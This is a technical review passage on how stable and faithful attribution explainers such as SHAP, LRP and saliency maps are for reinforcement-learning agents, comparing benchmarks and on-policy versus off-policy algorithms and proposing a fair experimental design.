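If an agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the state value V equals that Q-value, so the chosen action's advantage and its gradient are zero in every state. To explain such an agent's choice, one can instead subtract the average Q-value over all actions, or the Q-value of the second-best action, from the chosen action's Q-value.

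Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested explainers on the two parts separately. They trained DQN agents on four Atari games and compared five explainers that alter parts of the screen and measure how the network's output changes. They did not test gradient Saliency, IG or SHAP. Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square patch at a time and measures the effect on the chosen action's Q-value. SARFA gives more weight to regions that affect the chosen action in particular than to those that also affect the other actions.

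In the main test, Huber and colleagues started from a black screen, uncovered the pixels with the highest attributions first, and tracked either the Q-value or the advantage of the agent's original action. Higher test scores are better, but the Q-value and advantage columns use different scales.

| Explainer | Frostbite, Q-value | Frostbite, advantage | Pac-Man, Q-value | Pac-Man, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
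| Occlusion Sensitivity | 5.65 | 0.59 | 3.08 | 1.23 |
| SARFA | 1.53 | 1.22 | 0.83 | 1.70 |
| Random scores | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Which method is better depends on whether one wants to explain the agent's assessment of the game or its choice of move. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the on-screen score, while maps from the other methods regularly did. The score is a good indicator of how well the game is going, but it gives little reason to choose one move over another.

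These rankings also depend on how the test hides pixels. When Huber and colleagues started the test from random colours instead of a black screen, random maps scored higher than every explainer on the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Changing SARFA to use noise raised its Frostbite score on that test from 0.20 to 0.73, but its black-screen score fell to about the level of random maps.

Huber and colleagues also randomized the networks' weights from the output layer down, as Adebayo and colleagues had done with image classifiers. Most maps changed. The main exception was Noise Sensitivity, which blurs a small circle of the screen and adds up the squared changes in all the outputs. Its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the decision. Measuring only the chosen action's output made the maps far more sensitive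 to the weights, while replacing the blur with black made little difference. Huber and colleagues think the sum over all actions picks up any general disturbance in the output layer.

### When the map stays the same and the play changes

Two years earlier, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had examined what researchers conclude from such maps. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested some typical claims with Toybox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state. Their agents were actor-critic networks, and their explainers included the plain gradient.

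One claim came from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. A map highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at gaps. If so, the highlight should move when the gap moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and also mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, but the pattern did not reappear around the gap in its new position. This is evidence against the claim about the agent, but the map may still be accurate, because an agent that has learned to use gaps in only one part of the wall should get a different attribution when the gap moves.

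In Amidar, a maze game, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues fixed the displayed score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the attribution to the score followed almost the same course over time. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in attribution ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

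Atrey and colleagues conclude that a map does not determine how the agent will behave. That is right, but it can be true even when the explainer is accurate. For example, if a network's output includes the term 3 × score, that term's gradient with respect to the score is always 3, even though a change in the score may greatly change the output and the agent's choices.

Their remaining test checked whether enemies in Amidar received higher attribution scores when they were close to the player, as they seemed to. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and attribution was weak and had different signs for different enemies, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on their scores.

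### Relative input stability in six games

A later paper, *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024), measured stability directly. It compared seven explainers on agents for six games. In four of them, the state is a list of numbers: Lunar Lander, Cart Pole, Flappy Bird and Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game with 520 features. Breakout and Pong use images. The basketball agent is an actor-critic and the others are DQNs.

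Besides IG, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP, the benchmark includes SARFA, Perturbation Saliency (which blurs parts of the input) and a version of LIME. The seventh explainer, TabularSHAP, is new. It trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the agent and then explains the trees with TreeSHAP, so its stability depends partly on the trees.

The table gives relative input stability, the percentage change in the attribution divided by the percentage change in the input. Lower is more stable.

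| Explainer | Dunk City | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 1.02 | 2.65 | 30.73 | 11.40 | – | – |
| DeepSHAP | 1.26 | 2.62 | 21.10 | 7.36 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.42 | 3.13 | 18.52 | 10.73 | 0.66 | 5.49 |
| IG | 1.47 | 2.80 | 13.71 | 10.34 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| SARFA | 1.07 | 6.41 | 54.19 | 10.42 | 0.65 | 2.29 |
| Perturbation Saliency | 1.36 | 4.88 | 54.69 | 11.94 | 0.65 | 3.57 |
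| LIME | 1.90 | 2.87 | 34.06 | 14.69 | – | – |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP is the most stable, followed by IG and GradientSHAP, but DeepSHAP's lead is less clear than this ranking implies. DeepSHAP has the lowest value in three of the six games, IG in two and TabularSHAP in one. On the four games with numerical states, the average rank is 2 for DeepSHAP, 3 for both IG and TabularSHAP, and 4 for GradientSHAP.

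GradientSHAP ranks last on both image games. Noise between reruns may partly explain this, but the published table gives only one value per explainer and game, with no estimate of that noise.

The most stable explainer was not the most faithful one. Xiong and colleagues measured fidelity by replacing the highest- or lowest-scored features with zeros and checking whether the agent still chose the same action, and by adding a little noise to those features and measuring the change in the output. On the games with numerical states, TabularSHAP won seven of the eight comparisons that used zeros, and LIME won four of the eight that used noise. DeepSHAP won none of these 16, although it won four of the eight comparisons on the image games.

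Some features of these tests make the fidelity ranking uncertain:

- Zero can be a meaningful value. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, an angle of zero means that the pole is upright, so the agent receives false information instead of none.
- The noise test measures the output for one action. For a DQN, that output includes V(s), so a feature that raises all the Q-values equally looks important even if it never changes the agent's choice.
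- Xiong and colleagues ranked the features both by signed and by absolute scores and kept the better result. This gives a second chance to explainers with negative scores, but not to SARFA or Perturbation Saliency, whose scores are all positive.

The benchmark omits plain gradient Saliency and doesn't test discriminative power, for example by randomizing the network or comparing the attributions for two actions. The missing test matters because an explainer that returned the state as its attribution would beat all seven explainers on relative input stability in all four games with numerical states. Its attribution would change by the same percentage as its input, so its relative input stability would be at most 1.

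### SHAP for robots with continuous actions

Many agents output numbers instead of choosing an action from a list. A simulated robot, for example, sets a torque for each joint, and each torque has its own SHAP values. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues studied agents for a lunar lander and five simulated robots, with 8 to 27 features and 2 to 8 outputs. They explained each agent with KernelSHAP, using background rows from ten episodes of its own behavior.

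To find out how many background rows KernelSHAP needs, they first computed SHAP values for 1,000 states with backgrounds of 1 to 100 rows and compared them with values from a background of 1,000 rows. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N for N randomly sampled rows, and was lower with cluster centres. At 100 rows, their fitted curves for the lunar lander give an error of 0.046 standard deviations of the action with sampled rows and 0.012 with cluster centres. The difference was smaller for Ant, the robot with the most features, where the errors were 0.030 and 0.017.

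Hwang and colleagues found the opposite for a decision tree on credit data, where cluster centres moved the attributions much further from the full-background result. Averaging nearby rows may do less harm when the model is a network whose output changes gradually than when it is a tree that splits at sharp thresholds, but neither study tested this.

Engelhardt and colleagues call KernelSHAP remarkably robust, partly because the error hardly varied over five repetitions. But that error is averaged over 1,000 states and all features and outputs, so the top-ranked feature in a particular state could still have changed between runs. They also suggest that five background rows may be enough, on the criterion that the error should be well below the standard deviation of the SHAP values. That criterion is reasonable for finding features with large effects, but not for ranking features with similar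 scores.

Their second experiment compared SHAP values with the agent's performance. They averaged each feature's absolute SHAP values over states and outputs, then replaced that feature with its average value for 100 episodes and recorded the return. If SHAP identifies the features that matter for performance, replacing a feature with a higher SHAP score should lower the return more, so scores and returns should be negatively correlated.

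| Task | Correlation between SHAP importance and return with the feature hidden |
|---|---|
| Swimmer | −0.91 |
| Lunar Lander | −0.83 |
| Walker2d | −0.69 |
| Ant | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.53 |
| Hopper | −0.04 |

Hopper is a one-legged robot, and hiding any of its 11 features made the agent's return collapse, regardless of the feature's SHAP score. When Engelhardt and colleagues trained new agents without one feature, most still reached a return of about 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original agent. The original agent had learned to depend on every feature, including some that the task did not require.

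SHAP explained the size of the torque, not its consequences, so it had not made an error here. A small change in torque can topple a one-legged robot, while a larger one may hardly slow a swimming robot that can't fall over.

The same study shows that a sequence of attributions is easy to misread. At around the tenth step of a Swimmer episode, the SHAP value of one velocity drops from strongly positive to strongly negative. The torque also reverses, so the drop need not mean that the feature's role has changed. By completeness, at least one SHAP value has to change when the action jumps. In a linear policy with an average input of zero, each score is wᵢxᵢ, which changes sign whenever xᵢ does, even though the weight wᵢ is fixed. A test that compared attributions from one step to the next would count such changes as instability in the explainer.

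### Behavior, predictions and outcomes

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) had already set out why explaining an action or a value does not explain performance in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, which presents their SVERL framework. They extended this work in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which distinguishes three things one might explain: the agent's behavior, the outcomes of that behavior, and predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier applications of Shapley values often confused the three and never explained outcomes.

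One of their examples is a two-by-two grid with a goal above each column. The agent starts in the bottom row. Each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 10, so moving north is best in every square, with a Q-value of 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the top row.

Suppose we explain the Q-value of moving north from the bottom-left square. If the agent visits all four squares equally often, the steps are:

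1. With neither coordinate known, the average Q-value is 8.5.
2. With only the column known, it is still 8.5.
3. With only the row known, it is 8.
4. With both known, it is 8.

The Shapley value is therefore 0 for the column and −0.5 for the row. But an agent that couldn't see the row would still move north and still earn 8, so the row contributes nothing to its performance. The −0.5 correctly explains the prediction, but reading it as a contribution to the outcome would be a mistake.

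The score also depends on which states the background contains. If three quarters of the background states came from the bottom row of the grid, the average Q-value would be 8.25 and the row's score would be −0.25, with the same network and explained state.

Attributions can also miss features that matter. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its state value is zero in every position. Every square therefore gets a score of zero, including the two whose marks force the agent to block a line.

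To explain outcomes, Beechey and colleagues ask what the agent would do if it saw only the features in a set C:

π_C(a | s) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) × π(a | s′)

The sum runs over all states s′, and p(s′ | s_C) is the probability that the agent is in s′, given the features it can see and how often it visits each state. The agent therefore acts as it would on average in the states that look the same. The value v(C) in the Shapley formula is the expected return if the agent follows π_C in state s and its normal policy everywhere else. In the four-square grid, this correctly gives both coordinates a score of zero.

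Explaining the policy's action probabilities is a legitimate way to explain behavior, but it can mislead about performance. In another grid, one coordinate contributed more than the other to the probability of the best action in one square, yet the two contributed equally to the return. Knowing the first coordinate also made the worst action more likely.

Beechey and colleagues also criticize earlier work for using the standard SHAP software, which treats features as independent and can therefore evaluate the agent on states that never occur. SVERL uses conditional Shapley values instead, although these can assign importance to features that the policy ignores.

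Beechey and colleagues computed the values exactly for the small games in their 2023 paper. The largest was a version of Minesweeper with about 175,000 states. For larger problems, they propose sampling and estimating the returns by playing out episodes. How much the attributions vary between reruns would then depend on the randomness of the game and the policy, as well as on which feature sets are sampled.

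### Agents built on language models

The outcome of a long task can depend on dozens of actions, and an attribution for one output does not show which action went wrong. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in agents built on large language models, which work through a task by calling tools and reading the results.

The first experiment used an ordinary classification task, deciding whether a job advert was for an IT position. For a logistic regression on word frequencies, the feature rankings before and after a small change to the input had a rank correlation of 0.86. For a small convolutional network, the correlation was 0.61, so stability depended on the model even in this simple setting.

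The agent experiments used 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-search tasks. Another language model read the record of each run and marked whether the agent had broken any of six rules, such as keeping track of the current state of the task or choosing a suitable tool. In the airline tasks, the agent lost track of the state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but the paper's results table lists 22 failures and 28 successes.

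Chaduvula and colleagues then trained a logistic regression to predict success in the airline tasks from the six marks, and explained it with SHAP. SHAP ranked misunderstanding the user's intent, losing track of the state and using tools incorrectly as the most influential. They conclude that attributions can summarize which kinds of error are associated with failure, but can't locate the error in a particular run.

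The experiment supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. SHAP explained the logistic regression without using the agent's own inputs. Each run had only one mark per rule, with no record of the step at which the agent broke it, so no explanation of that regression could have located the error. Chaduvula and colleagues also did not measure a rank correlation for the agents to compare with the 0.86.

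An attribution can help locate a fault when it explains a single action from the information available at that step. Xiong and colleagues describe a fighting game in which computer-controlled players kept repeating a basic attack instead of following it with a special move. They used TabularSHAP to explain why the agent had not chosen the special move at the eleventh step of one episode. The main reason was a feature that marked the move as unavailable. The developers traced this to a bug in the game's interface, and after they fixed it, the agents learned the combination.

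## Do on-policy and off-policy agents differ?

An on-policy algorithm trains an agent only on data from its current policy, while an off-policy algorithm can also use data from earlier versions of the policy or from a different agent. If one kind of training reliably led to more stable attributions, people who need to explain their agents would have a reason to prefer it. No published study seems to measure this for several algorithms of each kind under the same conditions. Comparisons of agents are rare in general. Of the 29 works on summarizing policies in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), only two compare policies. The evidence is therefore indirect, and it doesn't show that either kind of agent has more stable explanations.

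### How six common algorithms learn

A2C (advantage actor-critic) plays a few steps with its current policy, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than its value estimate predicted, lowers the probability of the others, and discards the data. PPO (proximal policy optimization) works similarly but uses each batch of data for several updates. The policy changes slightly with each update, so PPO removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from what it was when the agent gathered the data. Both algorithms are on-policy, though PPO is only approximately so.

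DQN is off-policy. It stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. For a stored step with state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. This target uses the action that looks best now, whatever the agent did next at the time, so DQN can learn from data that an older policy gathered. QR-DQN is a variant that predicts a range of possible returns for each action and averages them to get the Q-value.

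SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) also learn from a replay buffer, but they have a separate policy network and are mostly used for continuous actions, such as a robot's torques. SAC adds an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy.

| Algorithm | Training data | Output that determines the action | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Current policy | Action probabilities | Usually |
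| PPO | Current policy, reused briefly | Action probabilities | Usually |
| DQN | Replay buffer | Q-values | No |
| QR-DQN | Replay buffer | Q-values, averaged from predicted returns | No |
| SAC | Replay buffer | Random policy | Yes |
| TD3 | Replay buffer | Deterministic policy | No |

PPO and DQN differ in all three properties, so comparing them can't show that the training data caused a difference. SAC and TD3 would help, because they combine off-policy data with a policy network, but none of the attribution studies below includes them. The benchmark by Xiong and colleagues can't isolate the effect of training data either, because its only actor-critic agent plays a different game from its DQN agents.

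### Four algorithms on four Atari games

The most informative comparison comes from Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten agents with each algorithm (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN), using different seeds, on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. For each agent, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to score the pixels of 50 fixed inputs, summed the scores within each object, such as the ball or paddle, and averaged the totals. They call the result an attention profile, although these networks have no attention mechanism.

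With 40 agents per game, there are 780 pairs of profiles. Beylier and colleagues ranked the pairs from most to least similar and calculated

R = (mean rank of pairs from different algorithms − mean rank of pairs from the same algorithm) / 390

R is 1 if every pair from the same algorithm is more similar than every mixed pair, and about 0 if the algorithm makes no difference. R was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pacman. The p-value was 0.01 in all four games, the lowest possible with 99 random regroupings.

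The profiles were therefore fairly consistent across seeds compared with the differences between algorithms. But each profile has only four or five objects and averages over 50 inputs, so the pixel scores for a single frame could still vary a lot. R also doesn't show which algorithm was most consistent, or whether A2C and PPO resembled each other more than they resembled DQN.

On-policy and off-policy agents do differ in Breakout. Early in training, all four algorithms shifted attribution from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and the paddle. Later, DQN and QR-DQN shifted it back and ended with about 60% of the total on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. Differences in skill don't explain this, because QR-DQN scored about 400 points, as A2C and PPO did, while DQN scored only about 200.

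Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour to check whether the agents relied on the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and part of the wall, which together cover a similar number of pixels to the bricks, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

The colour test also helps resolve an ambiguity in the DQN result. The remaining bricks are a good predictor of future reward, so they could affect all of a DQN's Q-values without affecting its choice of action. But the agents played differently with the new colour, which would not have happened if it had only raised or lowered all the Q-values equally.

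The main results don't depend on LRP. Beylier and colleagues repeated the analysis with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a method that blurs parts of the screen, using five agents per algorithm. Every method showed DQN and QR-DQN relying strongly on the bricks. SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight for A2C and PPO than the other methods did, perhaps because its noisier maps spread attribution from the ball and score display into the surrounding area.

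Several choices limit what the study can show about the two families. The fixed inputs all came from A2C agents, so the DQN agents responded to games played by another algorithm. In Breakout, using fresh inputs for each analysis changed some values during training but not the final pattern. The algorithms also had different settings, such as a discount factor of 0.98 for PPO and 0.99 for the others. The algorithm is also only one influence on the profile. In a separate experiment with A2C alone, two versions of Pong with different rewards produced profiles with an R of 0.97.

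### Smaller comparisons

In *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) introduced SILVER, which uses Shapley values to turn an agent's policy into a simple rule. It groups states by their Shapley values, finds states on the border between groups, and fits a linear function to those border states. They applied it to DQN, PPO and A2C agents for Cart Pole. Each rule pushes the cart right when a weighted sum of the four features is high enough.

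| Agent | Cart position | Cart velocity | Pole angle | Pole's angular velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.09 | 1 |
| PPO | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1 |
| A2C | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1 |

All three rules earned the maximum return of 500. The cosine similarity of their weights is 0.99 for DQN and A2C, 0.98 for DQN and PPO, and 0.96 for PPO and A2C. DQN, the off-policy agent, is therefore closer to each on-policy agent than the two on-policy agents are to each other. With only one rule per algorithm, though, another seed might change the order.

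The rules for Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, are harder to use. In the standard version, the car's speed never exceeds 0.07 and its position stays between −1.2 and 0.6. Within those limits, the printed rules for PPO and A2C always accelerate to the right, which can't get the car up the hill. Yet Li and colleagues report that both rules did better than the original agents, so the printed equations must contain an error or apply to rescaled inputs. They also call the extracted policies more stable, but by this they mean that returns varied less over ten episodes.

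Qian and Zhao (2025) extended the method to Ms. Pacman and Road Runner in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. They used a convolutional network to reduce each input to 16 features and computed SHAP values from 1,000 episodes for each algorithm. In Ms. Pacman, feature 12 was the most important for PPO, features 13 and 14 for DQN, and feature 11 for A2C.

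These numbers are comparable only if all three agents used the same feature-extracting network. If each agent learned its own, feature 12 in one has no connection to feature 12 in another, because the order of a network's internal units doesn't affect its behavior. Even two equally good PPO agents could then have different feature numbers at the top of their rankings. Qian and Zhao also acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning, which rules out matching them by what they represent.

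*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) makes the most direct claim about how on-policy and off-policy agents differ. Pandev trained five agents for a million steps on CoinRun, a platform game: DQN, PPO, two agents with an extra reward for curiosity, and a transformer agent that combines PPO with such a reward. Pandev applied GradCAM and LRP at five points in training and concluded that the on-policy agents, PPO and the transformer, shifted their attention more over time than the off-policy agents did.

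That claim has little support. Pandev gives no values for the rate of change and no results from repeated training runs. Pandev also describes DQN's maps as narrow and static in one place but broad and inconsistent in another. Even a reliable difference would not be evidence of instability, because an agent's attributions should change as it learns. DQN's reward stayed low and flat throughout, so its maps may have changed little because it learned little.

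### Could replay data be the cause?

Beylier and colleagues tested this directly by training DQN and QR-DQN agents on Breakout with replay buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps, using three agents per setting. A buffer of 100 steps holds only very recent play, so its data are close to on-policy. DQN's attribution to the bricks rose from about 25% with small buffers, near the level of A2C and PPO, to about 60% with large ones. The agents also became more vulnerable to a change in the bricks' colour as the buffers grew. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so something else must also contribute to its reliance on bricks.

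This is the best evidence that replay data affect attributions, because only the buffer changed. But the data in a small buffer are both newer and less varied. To separate these effects, one could fill a large buffer with fresh data by running many copies of the current agent in parallel.

The experiment measured how much attribution the bricks received, but did not compare how much this varied between seeds at different buffer sizes. Replay could plausibly increase or reduce that variation. A large buffer mixes data from many policies, which might make the training data more similar across seeds. It also keeps early exploration data for longer, and that data differs between seeds.

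### Q-values and action probabilities

A policy network usually turns one score per action into probabilities with the softmax function. For two actions with scores z, the gradient of the log-probability of moving left is

∇ log π(left) = π(right) × (∇z_left − ∇z_right)

A feature that raises both scores equally cancels out in this formula but still affects a Q-value. Attributions for a DQN's Q-value and a PPO agent's action probability can therefore differ in stability even if the agents choose actions in the same way.

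Suppose two training seeds produce agents whose Q-values have the gradients below. The preference for left is the Q-value for left minus the Q-value for right.

| What differs between the seeds | Q-value for left, seeds 1 and 2 | Cosine | Preference for left, seeds 1 and 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preference | (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.98 | (0, 2) and (0, −2) | −1 |
| Only the state value | (10, 1) and (0, 11) | 0.10 | (0, 2) and (0, 2) | 1 |

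In the top row, the shared value gradient makes the Q-value attributions look stable, as in the previous section. In the bottom row, they look unstable although the preferences are identical. So the choice of output to explain certainly affects apparent stability in principle, but the direction of the effect depends on the agents, and none of the studies above measured its size. Off-policy training doesn't cause this effect, since a user can explain the difference between two Q-values instead.

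### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus makes the policy change more gradually as the state changes. In a single decision between two actions, the policy that maximizes the expected Q-value plus α times the entropy chooses left with probability

π(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/α))

where d is the Q-value for left minus the Q-value for right. If d rises from −0.1 to 0.1, the probability rises from 27% to 73% when α = 0.1, but only from 47.5% to 52.5% when α = 1. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value would switch completely.

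A larger bonus therefore tends to shrink the gradients of the probabilities, which improves their max-sensitivity. But it doesn't necessarily change which features matter. The gradient of log π(left) − log π(right) is ∇d/α, so for fixed Q-values, changing α changes its length but not its direction.

An entropy bonus might also make attributions more stable across seeds. When two actions are equally good in every state, any way of choosing between them earns the same return, so the features that influence the choice may depend on the seed. With the bonus, the only optimal policy chooses each action with probability ½, so no feature affects the probabilities. Weight decay had a similar effect on the two identical features in the section on retraining.

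This is all conjecture about trained agents, because none of these studies varied the bonus and measured the attributions. It also doesn't predict a clear difference between on-policy and off-policy agents, because SAC is off-policy and always has a bonus, while Beylier and colleagues used one for A2C and PPO, which are on-policy.

### Variation between training seeds

Training seeds can greatly affect an agent's performance. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to develop new reinforcement-learning algorithms, reports the return for each of three seeds. The baseline DQN's return on Lunar Lander ranged from −31.6 to 180.0, and a new version of SAC solved a robot's pick-and-place task with only one of the three seeds. PPO varied less on the one-legged Hopper robot, where all three runs scored between 3,444 and 3,575.

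The tasks differ, so these figures don't show that off-policy training varies more. Returns are also a poor substitute for attributions. Some DQN runs on Cart Pole reached the maximum return of 500, so their returns can't reveal any remaining differences between them. The three Cart Pole rules from SILVER also all reached 500, even though their weights differed.

Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, measured how well attributions agree across seeds in networks that plan delivery routes by repeatedly choosing the next of 50 customers to visit. The study covers six kinds of solver and three explainers (the gradient, IG, and DeepLIFT, on which DeepSHAP builds). Between solvers of the same kind trained from different seeds, the highest-scored location matched about half of the time (0.50 to 0.52). When Afifi grouped the features into families, such as time windows or vehicle capacity,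 agreement on the leading family ranged from about 0.63 to 0.99.

Agreement on the location is far above chance, since random choices among 50 customers would agree 2% of the time. The higher agreement on families is less impressive because there are only a few. If the same family leads in 90% of steps for each of two solvers, they will agree at least 80% of the time even if their attributions are otherwise unrelated. The leading family also depends on the explainer. For one type of solver, gradients gave most weight to capacity and demand, while IG gave most to time windows.

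Solvers of this design usually learn with REINFORCE, an on-policy algorithm that makes successful sequences of actions more likely. The six kinds of solver differ in how they represent the problem and handle its constraints, and there is no off-policy group to compare them with.

| Possible cause | Effect on what attributions show | Effect on their stability |
|---|---|---|
| Replay data | Measured in Breakout, strong for DQN and weaker for QR-DQN | Conjecture |
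| Q-values instead of probabilities | Follows from the formulas | Can go either way, size not measured |
| Entropy bonus | Conjecture | Conjecture |
| Training seed | Measured on Atari games and routing tasks | Measured within algorithms, not compared between families |

### Explaining an agent from off-policy data

The data for an explanation can also be off-policy, whichever algorithm trained the agent. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) uses the term for data from agents that act differently from the one being explained. A hospital, for example, might have records of doctors' decisions but be unable to let a new agent treat patients just to collect data for an explanation.

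Their method, FastSVERL, is a faster way to estimate the Shapley values in the SVERL framework. Exact calculation has a cost proportional to the number of states times 2^d for d features. FastSVERL instead trains one network to predict what the agent would do on average if it could see only the features in a set C, by minimizing the average of

[π(a | s) − π̂(a | s, C)]²

over states, actions and feature sets. Many states look the same when some features are hidden, so the best prediction π̂ is the average of π over those states. Another network learns to predict the Shapley values of any state directly. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the method gives exact values if the networks are flexible enough and reach the best solution. In practice, the networks' own training seeds become a source of rerun variation.

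The average that π̂ learns depends on how often each state appears in the data, so data from an earlier policy can distort it. In the previous section's four-square grid, taking three quarters of the states from the bottom row changed the row's score from −0.5 to −0.25.

One general remedy is to weight each state by how often the explained agent visits it, divided by how often it appears in the data. The weights are 2/3 for the bottom row and 2 for the top row, which make the average Q-value 0.75 × ⅔ × 8 + 0.25 × 2 × 9 = 8.5 and return the row's score to −0.5. But weighting can make the estimate less stable. If only 1% of the data came from the top row, each of those states would need a weight of 50, and 1,000 states would estimate the average about as precisely as 40 from the agent's own play. The visit frequencies are also usually unknown, so the weights would have to be estimated.

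Explaining outcomes is harder, because SVERL has to estimate the return of an agent that acts with some features hidden. Beechey and Şimşek point out that old data may contain few or no examples of that behavior, while collecting new data requires more interaction with the environment.

A comparison of algorithms can mix up the two meanings. Suppose a researcher takes SHAP's background states from the replay buffer for DQN but from new episodes for PPO. The DQN explanations would then depend partly on older policies, and any difference in stability might come from the choice of background states.

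### A fair comparison

A simulated robot with continuous actions suits a comparison of the two families, because PPO, A2C, SAC and TD3 can all control it and all have a policy network. Researchers can explain the same output for each agent, such as the average torque for one joint after any final rescaling. For games with discrete actions, the nearest equivalent is the margin between two specific actions, which Afifi also used to explain why a solver preferred one customer to another. This margin is a difference in Q-values for DQN and in log-probabilities for PPO, so researchers should compare the attributions with measures that ignore scale, such as cosine similarity.

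The agents should also perform equally well. To arrange this, the researcher can save each agent regularly during training and use the first version that reaches a chosen return. Some agents may never reach it, and leaving them out makes an unreliable algorithm look more consistent, so the researcher should report how many failed.

All agents need the same test states and background data. Taking equal numbers of states from every algorithm's agents is fairer than taking them all from A2C, but some agents will face situations they would never reach on their own. Reporting the results separately for each algorithm's states would show whether this matters.

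The explainer's sampling noise needs its own estimate. If the researcher reruns the explainer n times on each agent and averages the scores, then

variance between agents = seed variance + (variance between reruns) / n

The table applies this formula to one feature's score, with invented numbers and five reruns per agent.

| | PPO | A2C | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between agents | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
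| Variance between reruns | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Variance between reruns, divided by 5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Seed variance | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

If the explainer were run only once per agent, SAC would have the highest total variance, 0.19, although its seed variance is the second lowest. The choice of algorithms affects the comparison even more. Comparing PPO with TD3 would suggest that off-policy agents are less stable, while comparing A2C with SAC would suggest the opposite. The average seed variance is 0.055 for the on-policy pair (PPO and A2C) and 0.05 for the off-policy pair (TD3 and SAC), a much smaller difference than the gaps within each pair.

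More seeds can't solve that problem, because a claim about families needs several algorithms from each. There are only six ways to assign four algorithms to two families of two, so even a perfect separation has a two-sided p-value of 1/3. With four algorithms in each family, there are 70 ways, and the lowest possible p-value falls to 0.03. These p-values are valid only if the algorithms are independent, which is doubtful when one is a modified version of another.

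Estimating each algorithm's variance still takes many seeds. For a roughly Gaussian score, ten seeds per algorithm give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in variance only if one standard deviation is about 2.5 times the other. Detecting a ratio of 1.5 takes about 50 seeds per algorithm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how several widely cited improvements on an Atari benchmark vanished or reversed once researchers accounted for statistical uncertainty. It also describes a more robust average that discards the top and bottom quarter of runs. This average is useful for comparing returns, but it would remove part of the variation that a stability study is meant to measure.

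The researcher should also check what the seed controls. For *GzDRL* (2026), a robot-simulation tool, the developers trained PPO five times with one seed and five times with different seeds, keeping the environment's seed and the hardware fixed. The learning curves coincided when the runs shared a seed and spread out when they didn't. Without this check, some of the apparent seed variance could come from a simulator or graphics card that gives slightly different results each time.

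When attributions differ between seeds, a behavioral test can help explain why. If one agent's attributions emphasize a joint's velocity and another's don't, the researcher can add noise to that velocity reading and compare how much each agent's torques change. If only the first agent's torques change much, the attributions reflect a real difference between the agents.
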